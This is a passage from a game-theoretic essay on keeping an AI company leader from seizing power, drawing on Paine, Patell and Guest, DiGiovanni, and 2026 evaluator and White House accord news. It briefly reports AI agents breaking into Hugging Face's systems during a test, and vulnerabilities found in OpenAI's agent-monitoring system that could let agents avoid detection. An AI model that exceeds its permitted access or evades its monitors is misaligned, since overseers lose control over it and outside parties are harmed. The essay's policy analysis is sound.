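In Paine's model, a ruler first decides whether to share power with a rival and then offers the rival a share of the remaining wealth. Sharing power guarantees the rival some benefits and lets the ruler transfer more in total. But it gives the rival a better chance of winning a fight, because a coup from inside the government is more likely to succeed than a rebellion from outside.

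Suppose a leader outside the government would have a 0.1 chance of seizing control, and a fight would destroy a fifth of the prize. The leader expects 0.08 of the prize from fighting, but the government can reliably transfer only 0.05, so the leader fights. A public office would guarantee the leader another 0.12, for a total of 0.17. If the office raises the leader's chance of success to 0.2, fighting is worth 0.16 and the leader accepts the offer. If it raises the chance to 0.3, fighting is worth 0.24 and the leader attempts a seizure with three times the original chance of success. An office that brings income and status but little control over AI would therefore be safer than one that brings control.

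A common enemy can change the result. In Paine's model, a third party may take over if the ruler and the rival fight. For the leader, this could be a foreign power. Suppose it has a 0.4 chance of taking over if the leader and the government fight, but only 0.1 if they cooperate. If the leader would get nothing under foreign rule, the share needed to keep the peace falls from 0.24 to 0.16, so the office and the transfer are enough after all. Paine gives the example of business owners in Malaysia, who had good reason to support the government while they feared a communist takeover.

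The effect reverses if the leader has less to fear from foreign rule. A leader who could keep just as much under foreign rule would need about 0.27, more than if there were no foreign threat. Paine compares this to the Egyptian army in 2011, which sided with the protesters against the president, expecting to do reasonably well if they won. A government that counts on foreign competition to keep an AI company loyal assumes the company's leader would lose a lot if the other country won.

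## What could make a shared outcome enforceable

Each obstacle to a deal calls for its own remedy. The table shows what a remedy has to change in the bargaining model.

| Obstacle to a deal | What a remedy has to change | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden strength or intentions | What the other side knows | Outside inspection |
| A coming power shift | The size or speed of the shift, or what the weakening side receives before it | Shared access, staged transfers, advance payments |
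| An advantage in striking first | The gap between the leader's chance when moving first and when moving second | Better defences against surprise, legal limits on sudden removal |
| A promise that someone will later want to break | The payoff from breaking it | Court penalties, assets held by a third party, technical limits on AI |

Inspection would have helped in the earlier example with strong and weak leaders, where society's best offer led to a seizure attempt 30% of the time. If inspectors could reliably tell the two kinds apart, society could offer 0.48 to a strong leader and 0.16 to a weak one, raising its average payoff from 0.684 to 0.744. The leader would still gain nothing from being believed, so society would have to reward leaders for accepting inspection or require it by law.

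In the example of surprise attack, the leader had a 0.5 chance of winning by moving first and a 0.05 chance if the government did. With a fifth of the prize at risk from fighting, a division can hold only if the gap between those chances shrinks from 0.45 to 0.25 or less. If society became harder to surprise, so that the leader's chance from moving first fell to 0.30, a 0.24 share for the leader would keep the peace. Alternatively, a law could require a court hearing before the government removed a chief executive. If this raised the leader's chance after a government move to 0.25, peace would require giving the leader a 0.40 share, so society would keep more of the prize by improving its defences.

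### Promising not to use a decisive advantage

Broken promises are the hardest problem to remedy when one side may become too strong for anyone to punish. Patell and Guest examine this problem for the United States, whose rivals might attack to stop it from gaining a decisive strategic advantage through AI. They are not certain that such an advantage is possible, but think rivals might fear it anyway. They propose "restraint", a strategy of not threatening other countries' survival even if AI would make that easy.

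In one model of the problem, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It can send a signal, and its rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival holds back, the United States gains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side loses 30 in an early war, and that an aggressive government gains 100 by exploiting its advantage while the rival loses 200. A restrained government gains nothing from exploitation.

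The United States could publicly promise restraint, so that it would lose its reputation if it broke its word. An aggressive government would keep the promise only if the penalty for breaking it were at least 100. If the penalty were 60, the government would make the promise, wait until it had the advantage, and then break it for a net gain of 40. Patell and Guest doubt that public anger would be a large enough penalty. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited. Foreign governments could do little to a country that dominated them.

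Spending money to show good intentions works even less well. A restrained government would spend up to 30 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would spend up to 130, because it would both avoid the war and exploit its advantage. So any expense that an aggressive government refused to pay would also be too large for a restrained one. The same is true of costs that continue into the future whatever the government does, such as maintaining a foreign base.

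A more promising signal is a payment that the government gets back only if it keeps its promise. This doesn't depend on anyone being angry enough to punish the government for breaking the promise, but the payment would still have to be at least 100. Committing that much might be politically impossible today, and losing what now seems a large sum might be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer.

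Intentions can also change. A new president may be more aggressive than the last, or the same president may become more aggressive as domination becomes possible. In the example, a rival that waits loses 200 if it is exploited, while a rival that attacks loses 30. It will wait only if the chance of exploitation is at most 15%.

This threshold helps explain why Patell and Guest think it would be so difficult to reassure a rival that is sure the United States will gain a decisive advantage and would want to exploit it. The remedies would have to cut the chance of exploitation from nearly 100% to 15%, which they think might take both a great deal of policy effort and technical breakthroughs. But a rival would already prefer to wait if it saw a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 50% chance that the United States would then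 exploit it, since the overall chance would be 12.5%. Modest reassurance could persuade a rival just above the threshold to wait, and it might have to last only until the rival caught up.

### From promises to physical limits

For the near future, Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures. The United States could appoint officials with a record of restraint, give Congress more control over the use of force, and keep talking to its rivals. It could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how developers want their AI systems to behave.

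Such rules need careful wording. A 2014 bill, which never passed, would have required the president to consult Congress about significant armed conflicts, defined as combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week. A similar definition today could leave out the attacks that rivals fear most, because an attack by AI weapons might involve no soldiers and end within a week.

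Patell and Guest's more speculative proposals would attach a penalty to breaking a promise or make breaking it impossible. In an escrow arrangement, the United States would give assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its word. For example, it could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. The host could destroy the chips if the United States attacked another country. The United States could benefit from the chips while they remained at risk, so there would be no date after which it could safely break its promise.

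They also discuss weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Such a weapon would have to determine who had started a war, and both sides would have reasons to deceive it. A weapon that disabled itself outside a permitted area would only have to detect its own location. Either way, rivals would need to be sure that the United States wasn't building other weapons without these limits.

Another proposal would automatically shut down important American assets if the United States attacked first. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent. If a participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Automatic punishment is harder to avoid but also harder to stop after a false alarm. The more severe it is, the more an enemy could gain by faking the evidence that triggers it.

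The strongest guarantee of a shared outcome would be AI that could not help its owner dominate other countries, or always refused to. Developers cannot yet make AI refuse that reliably, and someone with a model's weights can often remove its refusals cheaply. A restricted system might also help build an unrestricted successor, or make scientific discoveries that led to new weapons. Rivals would have to check the systems they knew about and establish that no secret ones existed.

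### What a company leader could use

Some of these tools would work better for a company than for a state, because courts can enforce an escrow agreement. But putting the leader's wealth in escrow would do little to prevent a seizure. A leader who failed would probably lose that wealth anyway, and one who succeeded could take it back.

Computing power is more useful because its custodian could switch it off during an attempt. In the first example, an attempt had a 0.2 chance of success and was worth 0.15 to the leader, while the lawful share was worth 0.05. If losing the computing power cut the chance of success below about 0.067, the leader would do better to keep the lawful share, even without a penalty. This works only if the custodian notices the attempt in time and the leader doesn't have enough computing power elsewhere to continue.

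A company could also train its AI to refuse to help anyone seize power, including the company's own chief executive. Coups once needed human helpers, who could refuse, and this training would restore some of that protection. It would do little if the chief executive could order a new version without the restriction. The restriction would be harder to remove if several people had to approve such changes and an outsider checked the finished model.

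A leader's intentions may change once a seizure looks easy, so the most important feature of any limits on their power is that the leader cannot remove them later. A leader who wanted to be trusted could accept directors with the power to dismiss the leader, but this would work only if the leader could not replace those directors first.

### AI agents that can prove what they will do

AI systems may eventually be able to make promises that people cannot. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, June 2026) describes how two AI agents might negotiate if each could prove how it would behave.

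Each agent in the model chooses a program that determines what to demand and what to do if bargaining fails. The program can respond to the other agent's program. In DiGiovanni's example, Alice demands everything if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in. Otherwise she insists on at least half, and fights if they disagree. Her commitment is conditional because it depends on Bob's program, and verifiable if Bob can check that she will follow it.

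Before settling on a program, the agents can make partial commitments, gather information about each other or develop better ways to prove what they will do. Alice might commit early to treating both sides by the same rules and decide the details later. The bargaining phase begins once each agent knows the other's chosen program. If their demands are compatible, they divide the resource. Otherwise, each carries out its plan for disagreement, which may be to fight or to leave the resource alone.

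This suggests that such commitments might prevent a surprise attack. Suppose the leader and the government each delegate their decisions to an AI agent. Each agent's program accepts a share of 0.30 for the leader if the other program does the same, and attacks otherwise. In the earlier example, the leader could expect 0.40 by surprising a peaceful government. But if the government's agent could read a plan to attack in the other program, it would attack too. With each side equally likely to move first, the leader would expect only 0.22 and would do better to accept 0.30. This would work only if the agents controlled the means of fighting and neither the leader nor any official could override them.

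The ability to make binding commitments can also cause fights. If Alice commits to taking at least half and Bob commits to taking 70%, neither can back down. Each may hurry to commit first so that the other has to give way. DiGiovanni notes that Alice might avoid learning about Bob's commitments to show him that he can't influence her by committing early. But this is risky, because Bob might do the same.

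DiGiovanni's model is a framework for further work and does not show that AI agents would reach agreement. He doesn't assume that their choices would form an equilibrium, that they would judge each other's commitments accurately, or that they could read each other's source code. He thinks AI systems might develop methods for checking an AI's internal workings.

He also assumes that commitments are fully credible, that there is no private information and that only two agents interact at a time. He doesn't expect private information or less credible commitments to change which ways of reducing conflict look most promising, but both are much of the problem in the leader's case. The model also leaves out the choices of human developers, and a company leader could retrain an agent that had made an inconvenient promise.

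### Sharing power and paying in advance

People could try some other remedies without waiting for such agents. One is to share access to the most capable AI, which would reduce the leader's advantage. Suppose giving the same systems to the government and rival companies cut the leader's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.03. In the first example, an attempt would then be worth about 0.02, less than the lawful share of 0.05.

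But sharing access to AI systems would also give other people the means to attempt a seizure, and some of them would have less to lose. If there were no penalty for failure, someone with a 0.03 chance of success and a lawful share of 0.01 could expect to gain by trying. A company might also keep its best system for itself, or cut off everyone else's access in a crisis. Sharing is more reliable if the recipients can run the systems themselves, but that makes misuse harder to stop.

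Staged transfers protect both sides as long as nothing else changes the balance of power. Suppose a rival company caught up just after the first step in the earlier four-step example, cutting the leader's chance of winning to 0.1. The leader would receive 1.58 units in total instead of 3.2, and a leader who expected this would not begin. A faster schedule would reduce the risk but make each step larger, and a large step can itself prevent a deal.

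A leader who is paid in advance, while still strong, could keep the money and attempt a seizure anyway. If nobody could take the payment back, the leader would keep it even after a failed attempt, so it would give the leader no reason to keep the peace.

A third party could solve this by holding the payment until the leader's strength had fallen. In this version of escrow, the government puts up the assets instead of the side that might misuse its strength. Both sides would need to trust the third party, which would have to keep the assets where neither could seize them. A fixed sum might lose its appeal as AI made everyone richer. Patell and Guest suggest letting an escrow fund grow with the economy, or using things that AI would not make more abundant, such as historical artefacts. A leader might prefer a share of future output, but would then depend on later governments to keep paying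 it.

### When inspection invites an attack

Inspection can cause a fight if it reveals that one side is temporarily weak. Suppose everyone knows that from the next period on, the leader would win a fight with probability 0.6. There is a 60% chance that the leader is already that strong, and a 40% chance that it would win now with probability only 0.1. As in the earlier examples, a fight destroys a fifth of the value and δ is 0.9.

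A government that doesn't know whether the leader is weak or strong does best to offer it 0.48 of every period's value. This leaves the government with 5.2 units, whereas confronting the leader is worth 4.8 on average. If inspectors report that the leader is still weak, confrontation is worth 7.2 units and waiting is worth at most 5.68. The government will then confront the leader at once, so a weak leader who foresees this will refuse inspection. Refusing may not help if strong leaders are willing to accept inspection, because it would suggest that the leader is weak.

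Inspectors could reduce this danger by reporting only whether the leader had kept an agreement. They might confirm that nobody had removed a model's restrictions, for example, without estimating the company's strength. But even a narrow report can reveal too much. Patell and Guest warn that more open oversight of secret American weapons programmes could reassure rivals but alert them that powerful AI weapons were coming.

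Inspection can also expose weaknesses in defences. In October 2026, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had found several new vulnerabilities. Finding them lets OpenAI repair them, but anyone who learns of them before they are repaired could use them to avoid detection. Security researchers often tell a company about such flaws before they tell the public. If the monitoring needs to catch the chief executive, this practice gives the information to the wrong person first, so someone independent of the chief executive should also receive it and check the repairs.

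### The companies' own promises

In 2026, the leading AI companies relied mainly on promises that they could revise on their own. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing powerful AI, had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped that pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

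A company gives up more by pausing when it has a close competitor. The old pledge therefore failed to bind Anthropic once its incentives changed, even if it had meant the pledge sincerely. This doesn't show that Anthropic's leaders want to seize power, and they may believe that pausing alone would leave less careful companies in front. But a rival or a government that had relied on the pledge would have had no way to enforce it.

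In September, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The timing was partly due to an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Embedded evaluators address the information problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems.

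Anthropic has gone further in carrying out its promise. On 15 October, it announced that METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted information. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish.

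Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which evaluators argued against embedding anyone with other significant business ties to the company.

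On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said the access fell far short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

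The terms also vary between assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons such as security or intellectual property. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. But Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo can publicly describe the limits on its work, which helps readers distinguish a clean result from an incomplete one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced to, but concluded that OpenAI had not met Altman's commitment.

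Even limited evaluations can reduce the risk of a seizure attempt. Suppose evaluators in the example with strong and weak leaders recognize half of the strong leaders and never mistake a weak one for a strong one. Society would make the larger offer whenever evaluators reported a strong leader, and the chance of a seizure attempt would fall from 30% to 15%. But a company that controls what evaluators see may be able to hide the cases that matter most, so the benefit could be much smaller.

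The assessments also mostly test for a danger other than a leader seizing control. Apollo will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control. A leader planning a seizure would want perfectly obedient AI, which might pass a test for disobedience. Employees and internal messages would be more likely to reveal such a plan, but they are among the sources OpenAI has restricted.

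Employees who fear for their jobs may also hesitate to talk to outside evaluators, which would limit what the evaluators can learn. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believed they were dismissed for communicating with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

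Neither company's programme would firmly bind a leader whose incentives changed. Apollo's pilot lasts four months, and OpenAI could decline to renew it. Anthropic has given up more control over publication, so METR could warn the public if the company became less cooperative. But the arrangement is still voluntary, and a warning would protect people only if a government or a board was ready to act on it.

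### The White House accord

The government's own agreement with the companies is also voluntary. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check that the monitoring works, hire independent auditors or evaluators, and make a board committee responsible for the whole process. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord is not a law and does not establish a common auditor or a single way of testing models.

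The companies have since agreed to some deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies would form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that they committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have the board committees meet by then. Deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but they don't make the consequences of breaking it any worse.

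Bad publicity may be enough to enforce the accord when complying takes little sacrifice, but it is unlikely to be when the stakes are high. In the earlier contract example, the leader stood to gain 0.28 per period by breaking an agreement. If public anger reduced that gain by only 0.05 per period, the leader would still break it.

The board committees could constrain a leader more than publicity would if they were independent and the board could dismiss the chief executive. They would then lower the leader's chance of success as well as improve the board's knowledge. A committee that depends on the chief executive for its information or its members' seats would do neither. The accord's controls also focus on whether AI behaves as its developers intend, so a committee could receive good reports about AI that was helping its chief executive take power.

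Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* notes that the accord mentions turning its measures into laws or regulations. A law could require companies to keep their evaluators, and it could protect employees who speak to the evaluators and punish executives who obstruct them. A leader could not cancel these duties by rewriting company policy, but enforcing them would still require a strong enough state.

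Existing law gives governments some power over the companies. California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI cannot end the lawsuit by withdrawing a pledge. But any judgment would come after the incidents and fall on the company. A leader considering a seizure would care mainly about whether anyone could still punish them personally.
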